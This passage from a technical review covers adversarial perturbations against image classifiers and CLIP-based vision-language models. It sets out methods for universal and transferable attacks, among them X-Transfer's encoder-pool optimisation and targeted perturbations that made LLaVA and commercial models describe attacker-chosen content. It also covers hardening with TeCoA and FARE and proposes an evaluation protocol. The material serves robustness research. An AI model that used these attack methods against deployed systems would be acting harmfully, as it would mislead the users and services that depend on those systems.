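Clipping, which keeps values between 0 and 255, also matters on long lines. A value of 200 that rises by one step per multiple reaches the limit at 55P. If the original values are evenly spread and P moves each by exactly one step, about 23% have reached a limit by 60P and 63% by 160P. At 255P, only a pattern of extreme values remains, determined by the signs of P rather than by the photograph. The far end of a line therefore tests how the network labels P more than how it labels the picture. Fort's formulas contain no clipping step, so some points on the longest lines may not be possible pictures. Within the budget, clipping doesn't help an attacker evade the protection,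 because a clipped picture is never further from the original than the unclipped one.

### Networks that are right only at the trained strength

Accuracy against a particular attack can rise as the perturbation budget grows, even though true robust accuracy can't, because a larger budget includes every smaller perturbation. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it takes a single gradient step of fixed size instead of running PGD. This training sometimes collapses, and the network then does very well against single-step attacks, occasionally better than on clean pictures, while its accuracy against PGD falls to nearly zero.

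A collapsed network tested at a range of strengths had high accuracy at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. It had learned to classify images correctly where the training perturbations landed, but not at points between there and the original image. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. Their remedy is to draw the step size at random for each pixel value. Training with several steps of PGD is much less prone to epsilon overfitting, but the problem is still a good reason to test any hardened network at several strengths below its budget.

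### When the original label stops being right

Let f(x) be the network's label for a picture x, c(x) the correct one, and x′ the perturbed picture. An attack can count as successful in three ways, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set side by side:

- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the network changes its label
- f(x′) ≠ c(x): the new label is wrong for the original picture
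- f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the new label is wrong for the perturbed picture

For an accurate network and a small perturbation, these tests nearly always agree, but at 60P they may not. If the perturbation has changed an image of a duck so much that it no longer shows a duck, a network that still returns "duck" passes the first two tests and fails the third.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used budgets of about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 64/255 on a subset of ImageNet to produce visible changes, and notes that perturbations this large could truly change a picture's class. Training a network to keep the original label against them would be impossible. Not every perturbation of that size changes the class, though. One computed on an undefended network usually looks like noise, and a picture of a duck with noise added still shows a duck unless the noise hides it.

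Hardening a network lowers the strength at which attacks begin to change what people see in a picture. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 pictures from attacks on their best adversarially trained network, and about a tenth of the pictures no longer fitted their labels at 8/255. They cite earlier work in which perturbations fooled people more easily when the attacked network was robust. So as a network improves, a larger share of the attacks that still succeed may be real changes to the picture.

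A network can also be too insensitive, keeping its old label when a small change alters the correct one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes how to make such changes to handwritten digits. The method finds a similar training picture of another digit, lines the two up, and copies over some of the differences. A change counts if more than 70% of the people asked agree on a new label. In an earlier study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), one hardened classifier gave the new, correct label to only 38% of such digits, compared with 54% for an ordinary one.

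Beyond the budget, a change of label by a robust network is only a rough guide to whether the picture has really changed. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used matched individual people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given answer. A better test is how often people agreed with 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. Those models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

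### Training for larger perturbations

The obvious way to cover more of the line is to train with a larger budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at five budgets and attacked each copy with 20 steps of PGD at every strength. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
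|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

Robustness learned at one budget generalises well to smaller budgets but poorly to larger ones, so Hou and Liu's conclusion that it generalises poorly to other budgets is too broad. The network trained at 8/255 does as well at 4/255 as the one trained at that strength, and its deficit at smaller strengths is no larger than its deficit on clean pictures. The network trained at 1/255 keeps only 20.5% at 8/255.

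Their own network takes the expected strength as an extra input, which adjusts its internal activations. It scored 93.9% on clean pictures, only slightly worse than the undefended network, and 45.2% at 8/255, better than the specialist at the larger strength. But these two figures come from different settings of that input, and a defender who doesn't know how strong the next perturbation will be has to choose one.

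Beyond 8/255, the cost rises steeply. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports these CIFAR-10 accuracies, where an arrow means that training moved from the first budget to the second:

| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255 → 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255 → 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

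The last network is nearly useless on clean pictures and still gives no assurance about 33P to 60P in the example. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) found that existing defences did poorly when trained at 16/255. Its own method worked best at about that size and also raised accuracy at 8/255, so 16/255 isn't hopeless. No result here comes close to 60/255.

Adversarial training at a small budget can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), a ResNet-50 for 100 ImageNet classes had 79.0% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 79.3% with adversarial training at a budget of 0.25 (an L2 norm, judging by its size). Its accuracy under attack at 0.25 rose from 45.9% to 73.6%. Training at a budget of 3 lowered clean accuracy to 69.9%.

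Both the drawbacks and the benefits depend on strength, so a score at one strength can mislead. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, estimated the smallest successful perturbation for each of 1,000 pictures and plotted accuracy against strength for 30 hardened networks. When they ranked the ten ImageNet networks at different L∞ strengths, every one moved by at least two places. On CIFAR-10, the network with the best L∞ record over the whole range scored 66.7% at 8/255, slightly below two others with 67.9% and 67.8%. For attacks that work at many strengths, the full curve is probably a better guide than a score at one strength.

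### More pixels for the attacker

In Fort's run with 1,024 photographs, the number that one perturbation could send to their target labels seemed to grow with the logarithm of the resolution, though Fort judged this by eye. Enlarging the photographs from their original 32 × 32 pixels gave the attacker more freedom to draw fine patterns but added no real detail to the photographs themselves.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested resolution more systematically, on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They shrank large originals to four sizes and trained separate networks for each, 192 in all. They then measured the mean squared change to the pixel values that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. These are their results for a ResNet50 on the food photographs, converted to a typical change per value (the root mean square)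 in steps out of 255:

| Defence | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Denoising | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Adversarial training helped far more than either kind of preprocessing at every size, but none of the defences stopped the decline. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 on the food photographs and by a factor of more than 20 on the AI-generated pictures.

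Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as resolution increases. This is right in the sense that the perturbations needed are less visible, but their L2 norm is often no smaller. A 400 × 400 picture has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one, so the L2 norm needed against the adversarially trained network in the table rose from about 2.0 to 5.2.

The linear model's rule, n = (ε/r)², predicts that the number of pictures one perturbation can change rises five- to sixfold from the smallest size to the largest if the average change per value is fixed. If the L2 budget is fixed, the predicted number falls by a factor of seven. Fort's perturbations had roughly equal L2 norms at every resolution and still changed more pictures at the higher ones, which doesn't fit the second prediction. But Fort attacked one network through enlarged photographs, while Malekzadeh Goradel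 and colleagues trained a new network for each size. Fort's perturbations may also have been too large for the linear model.

### The theory of input dimension

One proposed explanation is a fact about high-dimensional cubes. Let each picture be a point in a cube with one side for every pixel value, running from 0 to 1. Any region that fills at least half the cube lies within an L2 distance ε of all but a fraction

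e^(−πε²)

of the cube's volume. At ε = 2 the fraction is about 3 in a million, however many dimensions there are. In a 224 × 224 picture, a distance of 2 is only 1.3 steps per value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

A targeted attack has to reach one class, whose region may be much smaller than half the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that if the region has volume V, the attacker needs an extra distance of only about

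√( ln(1/V) / π )

For V = 1/1,000, that is 1.48. If it is spread evenly, each value changes by almost 7 steps in a CIFAR-10 picture but only 1 step in a 224 × 224 picture. The extra change per pixel needed to choose the label therefore shrinks towards zero as resolution grows.

The theorem assumes that real pictures of each class are spread fairly evenly through the cube. The researchers checked this and found that each class instead occupies a tiny part of the cube, and that this part shrinks at least exponentially as dimensions are added. With realistic numbers, the theorem's lower bound on the success rate is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that every class keeps a fixed share of the volume. The researchers call this reasonable for an accurate classifier, but nearly all of the cube is noise, and how a network labels noise doesn't affect its accuracy on photographs.

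Their experiments partly support the theory. On the food photographs, forcing a chosen label took 3.6 times the mean squared change needed to produce any wrong label at 64 × 64, and 2.6 times at 400 × 400. On the AI-generated pictures, the ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9, which they attribute to the tiny size of the perturbations. By the 1/r² rule, a multi-attack with chosen targets would work on about a third as many pictures as one that accepts any error.

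Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the regions of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was over 90% sure of a class, and measured in how many dimensions the resulting pictures varied. The pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and over 130,000 of 150,528 for an ImageNet one, while real photographs of one class vary in about 20. Much of that variety may come from the starting points, because each search began at noise and stopped at the first success. The result still suggests that noise is close to every class at both resolutions. Across 18 networks, the regions of the more robust ones had fewer dimensions and lay further from other pictures, so adversarial training does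 seem to change this geometry, though not nearly enough to match people.

### What downsizing removes

A defender could remove the extra pixels by shrinking the picture. Averaging it down from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 turns each block of 49 values into one. If the perturbation moves each value up or down by 8 steps at random, the block's average typically changes by only about 1 step. But an attacker who knows about the shrinking can move all 49 values in a block the same way, so the average still changes by the full 8 steps.

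On the food photographs, fooling the adversarially trained network at 400 × 400 took a typical change of 1.9 steps. If the defender averages each picture down to 64 × 64 and uses the network trained for that size, the attacker needs 4.5 steps, 2.4 times as much. The gain is smaller if the resizing software skips pixels instead of averaging them, because the attacker can concentrate on the pixels that are kept.

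At low resolution, the classifier also loses detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that low-resolution networks usually had lower clean accuracy, so high-resolution networks could still be more accurate when perturbations were very small.

### Whether a perturbation survives resizing

A perturbation computed for one image size often fails at another. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that enlarging pictures from 330 × 330 to 331 × 331 was enough to stop per-image perturbations from transferring. The new pixel grid gradually shifts relative to the old one, by a whole pixel across the picture. In places, each new value is therefore an even mix of two neighbouring pixels, which cancels out fine patterns there.

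*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) measured how resizing affects attacks on a network that labels every pixel of a scene. Running at half size, the network kept only 18.0% of its normal score under an iterative attack computed at that size, but 96.9% under perturbations computed at full size. Resizing didn't protect the network when the attacker computed one perturbation for several sizes together. That attack cut the score to 20.0% of normal, almost as low as the attack computed for half size alone.

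Resizing an image weakens a perturbation less if the image is then returned to its original size. *CAAD 2018* (2018) resized images from 299 pixels across to 399, then 199, then back to 299. This made gradient-based attacks computed on another network only slightly less effective. The resizing removed the perturbation's finest detail, but the rest of the pattern lined up with the network's filters again.

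Attackers often resize pictures at random while computing a perturbation, hoping that it will transfer better. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that this makes transfer worse when the substitute network is robust. The harm depended on how strongly the resizing smoothed the picture, and a gentler method roughly halved it.

For universal perturbations, the most direct evidence comes from image search. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) attacked systems that accept pictures of any size. On two of them, perturbations fitted at a single size, either 362 × 362 or 1,024 × 1,024, did less than half the damage of one fitted over random sizes. Fitting over too wide a range of sizes also weakened the attack. Xu and Singh's universal perturbations withstood small changes of size, along with rotations and shifts, which suggests that covering a narrow range weakens the attack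 only slightly.

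## Shared perturbations against current vision-language models

Many systems that search, caption or answer questions about pictures rely on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on captioned pictures from the web to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers). It classifies a picture by choosing the phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

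Developers often build vision-language models, which can describe a picture or answer questions about it, by connecting a CLIP image encoder to a language model. Two open models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use the same OpenAI encoder. The language model gets its information about the image only from the encoder's embedding, so a perturbation that distorts the embedding can mislead every system built on that encoder.

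### One perturbation for many encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed universal perturbations meant to fool encoders that the attacker has never seen. The task is to

find δ that minimises the average of sim(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)) over images x and encoders fᵢ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 12/255

where sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The formula contains no labels or captions, so the perturbation isn't tied to one task.

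The encoders come from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 public ones. Computing gradients through all of them at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer uses a quarter of the pool at a time:

1. Score each encoder by how little the current perturbation has changed its embeddings lately, plus a bonus if the attack has seldom used it.
2. Select the encoders with the highest scores.
3. Average their losses, move every value of δ by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average, and project δ back within the budget.

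The attack therefore concentrates on the encoders that are hardest to fool. Using one encoder per step from the pool of 16 worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8.

Huang and colleagues define success as the share of the clean score that the perturbation destroys. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, for example, the success rate is 75%. None of the encoders they tested was in a pool. The first row of the table averages over nine encoders and eight datasets, and the others measure how well captions of everyday photographs match captions written by people:

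| Success rate (%) | Best earlier perturbation | X-Transfer, one encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with CLIP | 51.6 | 48.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Captions, OpenFlamingo | 22.9 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 53.3 |
| Captions, LLaVA | 17.2 | 9.4 | 21.0 | 24.2 | 29.6 |
| Captions, MiniGPT-4 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 28.6 |
| Captions, BLIP2 | 13.0 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 52.9 | 64.1 |

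The average for classification covers results from 57.1% on one set of everyday objects to 97.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the pool of 64 achieved 63.4%.

A vision-language model inherits only part of its encoder's weakness. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder, but the same perturbation cut one model's caption score by 53.3% and the other's by 29.6%. The gap is even wider between BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4, which also share an encoder. Vulnerability evidently depends a great deal on how developers connect the encoder to the language model and train the combination.

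Huang and colleagues also made targeted perturbations, which move every picture's embedding towards that of a chosen sentence. With the pool of 64, CLIP encoders matched 80.4% of pictures to the attacker's sentence. The language models followed the target less closely. When the target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, LLaVA described a city at night as "A shark is flying over a city." When the target was a threat to destroy the user's belongings, LLaVA described a cityscape with luggage and bags. The researchers' measure of shared phrases averaged only 11 to 18, apparently out of 100, for photographs from the main captioning dataset, although they say that the responses closely match the target sentences.

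### Why a larger pool helps

A perturbation computed on one encoder partly exploits quirks of that encoder's parameters, which are useless against any other. Suppose that, for a given picture, each encoder has one direction in which it is easiest to mislead, and that the cosine between any two encoders' directions is c. If the attacker adds up the directions for N encoders, the cosine between the sum and the direction for a new encoder is

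c × √( N / (1 + (N − 1)c) )

For c = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, this is 0.10 with one encoder, 0.25 with 16, 0.28 with 32 and 0.30 with 64. It rises because the encoders' quirks largely cancel while what they have in common adds up, but it can never exceed √c, or about 0.32. The measured success rates level off in a similar way.

The larger pools also contained bigger and more varied encoders, so the improvement may not come only from having more encoders. Variety matters because perturbations computed on convolutional encoders worked poorly against vision transformers, a newer design.

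The rule for selecting encoders contributes much less to the attack's success than the pool does. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave a success rate of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the full method and 48.4% for a single encoder. In these figures, about nine-tenths of the gain over a single encoder comes from having a pool, although Huang and colleagues credit the attack's success mainly to the scores used for selection.

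### Commercial models

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, needed only one CLIP model to attack commercial systems. They computed a universal perturbation with the target "hen" and a budget of 16/255, while randomly rotating, shifting and partly covering the pictures. They then submitted 100 perturbed pictures to each system by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned a hen for 80% of the pictures, GPT-4 for 64% and GPT-4o for 54%. These figures include answers that also named the real subject; the models named only the hen for 52%, 34% and 16% of pictures, respectively. For another 24%, GPT-4o recognised the hen as an unnatural layer over the photograph.

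A later attack in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) accepts any picture as its target, whereas X-Transfer's tests used ten fixed sentences. At 16/255, its success rate on unseen images was higher than that of the best earlier universal attack by 23.7 points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. All of these models have since been replaced by newer ones, on which the success rates may be quite different.

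### Hardening a CLIP encoder

Adversarial training works on CLIP too, and usually starts from the finished encoder because training a new one would cost far too much. The two standard methods are TeCoA, from 2023, and FARE, from 2024. Both compute a separate perturbation for each training picture and change only the image encoder, f. TeCoA uses labelled pictures and aims to find

min over f of the average of [ max over δᵢ of CE(similarities of f(xᵢ + δᵢ) to the class names, yᵢ) ]

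FARE needs no labels. With f₀ for the original encoder, it aims to find

min over f of the average of [ max over δᵢ of ‖f(xᵢ + δᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)‖² ]

FARE trains an encoder to keep the embedding of a perturbed image close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) explains that a developer can therefore put the hardened encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest, with little loss of performance on clean images. TeCoA's encoder is less suitable for this because its training ties the embeddings to one set of class names.

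TeCoA originally used a budget of 1/255 and two steps of PGD. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), ten steps and a different optimiser work better. Most recent comparisons train at 2/255 or 4/255. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, trained a large encoder with each method and with their own combination of the two, CARE. These are its accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent. ImageNet counts for half of each figure and 13 other datasets for the rest:

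| Method and training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 74.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 70.1 | 53.0 | 32.2 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| CARE, 2/255 | 72.2 | 56.2 | 35.3 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 64.7 | 51.5 | 38.1 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 32.9 |
| CARE, 4/255 | 70.2 | 56.1 | 40.8 |

The weighting favours TeCoA because all the encoders were trained on ImageNet and TeCoA depends most on ImageNet's class names. On the other 13 datasets, FARE and TeCoA score almost the same when trained and tested at 4/255, with 32.4% and 31.9%.

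Smaller encoders do worse. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) trained a small encoder and attacked it at the same strength used in training, averaging results over 16 datasets. As that strength rose from 1/255 to 4/255, accuracy under attack fell from 38.7% to 17.9% with FARE and from 44.4% to 22.2% with their own method. The training images also matter. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that TeCoA encoders trained at 4/255 on a reduced version of ImageNet had only 11.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacked at that strength.

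Hardening the encoder also protects the language model that uses its output. Nguyen and colleagues found that LLaVA with the ordinary encoder correctly answered 74.5% of questions about one set of clean photographs and 2.9% under per-image attacks at 2/255. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it correctly answered 68.3% on clean photographs, 40.7% under attacks at 2/255 and 30.5% at 4/255.

### Attacks stronger than the training budget

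X-Transfer's budget of 12/255 is three times the largest of these training budgets, so under the risk inequality, robust accuracy at 4/255 gives no upper bound on the errors it can cause. Hardened CLIP encoders probably lose most of their robustness well before 12/255, as ordinary classifiers do. Even at 4/255, a TeCoA encoder with 38.1% robust accuracy could mislabel up to 61.9% of images under a shared perturbation.

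Huang and colleagues attacked two hardened encoders, both trained at 2/255, and both still held up well. The perturbation at 12/255 removed 13.4% of the FARE encoder's accuracy and 6.6% of the TeCoA encoder's, compared with at least 69.2% for ordinary encoders.

Two other kinds of universal perturbation were much more effective. A perturbation with a small L2 norm destroyed 58.3% of the FARE encoder's accuracy and 27.0% of the TeCoA encoder's. A visible patch destroyed about 96% of both. Huang and colleagues suggest that the encoders are vulnerable because they were trained only against L∞ perturbations. But the attack penalises large L2 perturbations and patches without setting a fixed limit on their size, so they may simply have been stronger. On ordinary encoders, the patch's success rose from 49.9% with the pool of 16 to 96.0% with the pool of 64, but the researchers also relaxed the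 penalties for larger pools, so some of the increase may come from bigger patches.

Xu and colleagues tested their perturbation on 13 hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench. Its default budget was 32/255, while adversarial training for these classifiers typically uses 8/255. The hardened classifiers assigned 15% to 30% of perturbed images to the target class, compared with over 90% for ordinary classifiers, and still labelled 56% to 64% correctly. By contrast, per-image attacks of the same size as Xu's perturbation left Crawford and colleagues' hardened network with almost no accuracy.

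They also put DiffPure in front of ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, purification lowered the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 48.8% and raised accuracy on perturbed images from 1.1% to 40.2%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 5.8% to 27.4%. These are poor results for DiffPure, given that the perturbation wasn't designed to survive purification. However, the perturbation budget of 32/255 is four times the one DiffPure is usually tested against on CIFAR-10.

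Another preprocessing defence, TPAP, stopped the targeted attack without restoring the correct labels. On ImageNet, it reduced the share of pictures labelled "hen" from 70.6% to 0.6%, but accuracy on the perturbed pictures fell from 7.5% to 5.2%.

In the tests on hardened models, the attackers computed their perturbations on ordinary encoders. X-Transfer's pools contained no encoder hardened with TeCoA or FARE. The low success rates therefore measure only how well perturbations transfer from ordinary models to hardened ones, not how well a shared perturbation computed on the hardened encoder itself would work, either at 12/255 or within the perturbation limit used in the encoder's training.

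### Perturbations computed on hardened models

Transfer from ordinary models to hardened ones turns out to be unusually weak. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, computed per-image perturbations on four small ImageNet classifiers and tried them on eight larger ones. Every classifier had an ordinary version and a version with adversarial training at 2/255. The attack budget was 16/255, and the table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 pictures:

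| Target | Clean | Perturbations from ordinary models | Perturbations from hardened models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Hardened | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Perturbations from ordinary models reduced the hardened targets' accuracy by about a quarter, while those from hardened models reduced it by about four-fifths. Whether the source model was hardened mattered much less for ordinary targets, except sometimes when the source and target had closely related designs. For example, DenseNet201 was more vulnerable to perturbations from an ordinary DenseNet121 than from a hardened one.

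Awad and colleagues attribute the pattern to which parts of an image the networks use. Their maps of influential pixels show that an ordinary network relies on feathers and background texture to recognise an ostrich, while a hardened one relies on the head, body and legs. Different hardened networks learn to use the same parts of the object, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts for one network also disrupts them for the others. This fits Crawford and colleagues' results on blind spots and features.

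Hardening did not fail within its training budget of 2/255, although the researchers call the result a paradox. An attack at 16/255 is eight times as strong as the training attacks, and PGD at only 5/255 reduced the hardened DenseNet201 to 9.7% accuracy. Within 2/255, a perturbation made for another model can't do more damage than the worst one for the target.

Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, found a similar effect with CLIP encoders. They perturbed each picture so that one encoder would match it to a chosen class name, then measured how much an independent ResNet-50's score for that class rose relative to its scores for other classes. Perturbations from ordinary CLIP were the most successful as measured by the encoder under attack, but the least successful as measured by the ResNet-50. At 16/255, perturbations from a FARE encoder raised the score by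 1.8 units more than those from ordinary CLIP, and those from a TeCoA encoder by 2.6 units more. At 64/255, the differences were 2.6 and 4.5. At 4/255, the results differed little between encoders.

The best result at 64/255 was 5.24 units, slightly below the 5.37 achieved by blending the picture half and half with a real photograph of the target class. Hardened encoders are therefore better sources of transferable perturbations mainly when the attacker can make large changes.

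### When one model's defence helps to attack another

Both studies used per-image perturbations, but their results suggest that adding hardened encoders to the pool would improve X-Transfer. A hardened encoder probably shares more of its easiest attack directions with other hardened encoders than an ordinary encoder does, which means a higher c in the formula for larger pools. If so, the 6.6% and 13.4% success rates greatly underestimate what a well-prepared attacker could achieve at 12/255.

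Some of a hardened model's apparent safety may therefore come from attackers' use of ordinary models. That advantage shrinks as more developers publish hardened encoders. It disappears if many products adopt the same one, because attackers can then compute gradients on the encoder those products use. Developers who keep ordinary encoders would lose less, since perturbations made on ordinary models already work well against those encoders.

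Keeping hardened encoders secret wouldn't help much, because most attackers could harden one themselves. Cui and colleagues hardened a small CLIP encoder with FARE in about three hours on two consumer graphics cards. Awad and colleagues propose that evaluators also measure how well perturbations computed on a hardened model transfer to others. That would be useful to know, but it isn't a reason to leave a model unhardened, because ordinary CLIP has almost no accuracy under per-image attacks at 2/255, and the protection from hardening at that strength doesn't depend on which model the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

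## Tests that would answer the question

Nobody appears to have published a multi-attack or a scale-independent attack computed on a classifier that uses adversarial training or input preprocessing. Fort attacked only undefended networks, individually or in groups. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their later defence with per-image attacks, as did Zhang and colleagues when they re-evaluated it.

The gap is easy to miss because "multi-attack" usually means something other than fitting one perturbation to many images. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses the word for tests with several types of attack, such as a benchmark of 16 models under nine types at 20 strengths each.

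### The closest tests so far

Xu and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on CLIP and tested it on a hardened ImageNet network with 78.0% clean accuracy. The network classified 5.9% of the pictures as the attacker's target class and ranked that class in its top five for 20.3%. The best of four rival attacks reached 2.6% and 7.6%. These rates are low, but the perturbation was never fitted to the hardened network and had the same target for every picture.

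*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports both per-image and universal attacks on the same eight ImageNet networks, seven trained without labels and one with them. The network trained with labels kept 35.3% accuracy under one configuration of PGD and 0.4% under another, so a universal attack could look stronger or weaker than a per-image one merely because of the settings used.

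*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes the method closest to a multi-attack with a budget. The method searches for one perturbed image that fools many models, using PGD on the average loss of the models not yet fooled. Swapping the roles of images and models gives most of what a test of shared perturbations needs.

### Eight systems to compare

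A first test could use four ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, which take little compute to train. One gets ordinary training, two get standard adversarial training at 4/255 and 8/255, and the fourth gets shared adversarial training with heaps of 64 pictures. The evaluator should adjust the fourth network's perturbation budget during training until its clean accuracy matches that of the 8/255 network. Without this adjustment, the choice of settings could decide the result, because in Mummadi and colleagues' experiments shared training tended to do worse than standard training at identical settings but better at equal clean accuracy.

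Each network also needs a second version that is trained and tested with a bilateral filter in front of it. The filter was the best of the ten methods that Mopuri and colleagues tried against universal perturbations. An attacker can also compute gradients through it, so if an attack on the filtered network fails, gradient masking is a less likely reason than it would be with quilting or a diffusion model.

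### Four attacks at matched budgets

All four attacks run at L∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Each attack may compute up to 500 gradients per image from each of five random starts.

The **per-image attack** is AutoAttack followed by PGD. The evaluator runs it once counting any wrong label as a success and once counting only the label that the multi-attack must produce.

The **multi-attack** uses lists of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 pictures. Fort's version needs a budget, and it also needs a better loss, because cross-entropy keeps rewarding the attacker for pictures that already have their target label. With tᵢ for the logit of picture i's target class and oᵢ for the highest logit of any other class, the attacker can instead

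find P that minimises the average over i of max(0, oᵢ − tᵢ + κ), with ‖P‖∞ ≤ ε

where κ is a small safety margin. A picture that has safely reached its target adds nothing to this loss. If P later moves and the picture slips back, it counts again. After each step, the attacker projects P back within the budget and clips the perturbed pictures to valid pixel values.

The evaluator can use about 1,000 pictures at each list size up to 32, then switch to 32 separate lists at each larger size. The whole series would use about 20,000 pictures and require about 10 million gradients per random start for each system and budget, which is manageable for a ResNet-18. A random purifier with 20 draws per step would need 200 million gradients, each through a diffusion model, so a test of purifiers would have to stop at much shorter lists.

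The **universal attack** uses 10,000 training pictures to compute a perturbation and unseen test pictures to score it. A defence could look good only because the evaluator chose a weak algorithm to compute the perturbation. According to *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), the original 2016 algorithm changed 84.3% of AlexNet's labels and a newer one, SGA, changed 97.0%. With only 500 training pictures, the figures were 48.7% and 94.9%. The evaluator should also compute the perturbation on the system under test, because the SGA perturbation made for AlexNet changed only 34.3% of a ResNet152's labels.

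In the **sweep over strength**, the evaluator looks for a perturbation P such that adding αP to a picture produces the same wrong label for α from 1 to 16, with 16P exactly at the budget. The evaluator tests single pictures first, then lists of pictures that share one P. An extra run with 16P at 32/255 covers strengths well beyond the training budgets.

The **sweep over resolution** needs larger photographs than those in CIFAR-10. The evaluator shrinks the originals to 64, 128 and 256 pixels across and trains separate networks for each size. A second set, enlarged from the 64-pixel versions, would separate the effect of extra pixels from that of extra detail. Both sets need a run at a fixed L∞ budget and another at a fixed L2 budget, because the linear model makes opposite predictions for the two budgets.

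### What to measure

For systems without randomness, the evaluator should use only pictures that the system labels correctly before the attack, so that every error is the attack's doing. Four numbers then describe the results at each budget:

- F, the fraction fooled: the share of pictures to which the shared perturbation gives a wrong label, or the chosen one if the attack has targets.
- J(n), joint success: the share of lists of n pictures on which one perturbation fools every picture.
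- n*, the largest batch fully fooled: the largest n for which J(n) is at least 50%.
- R, the ratio to the ceiling: F divided by V, where V is the share of the same pictures that the per-image attack fools under the same rule for success.

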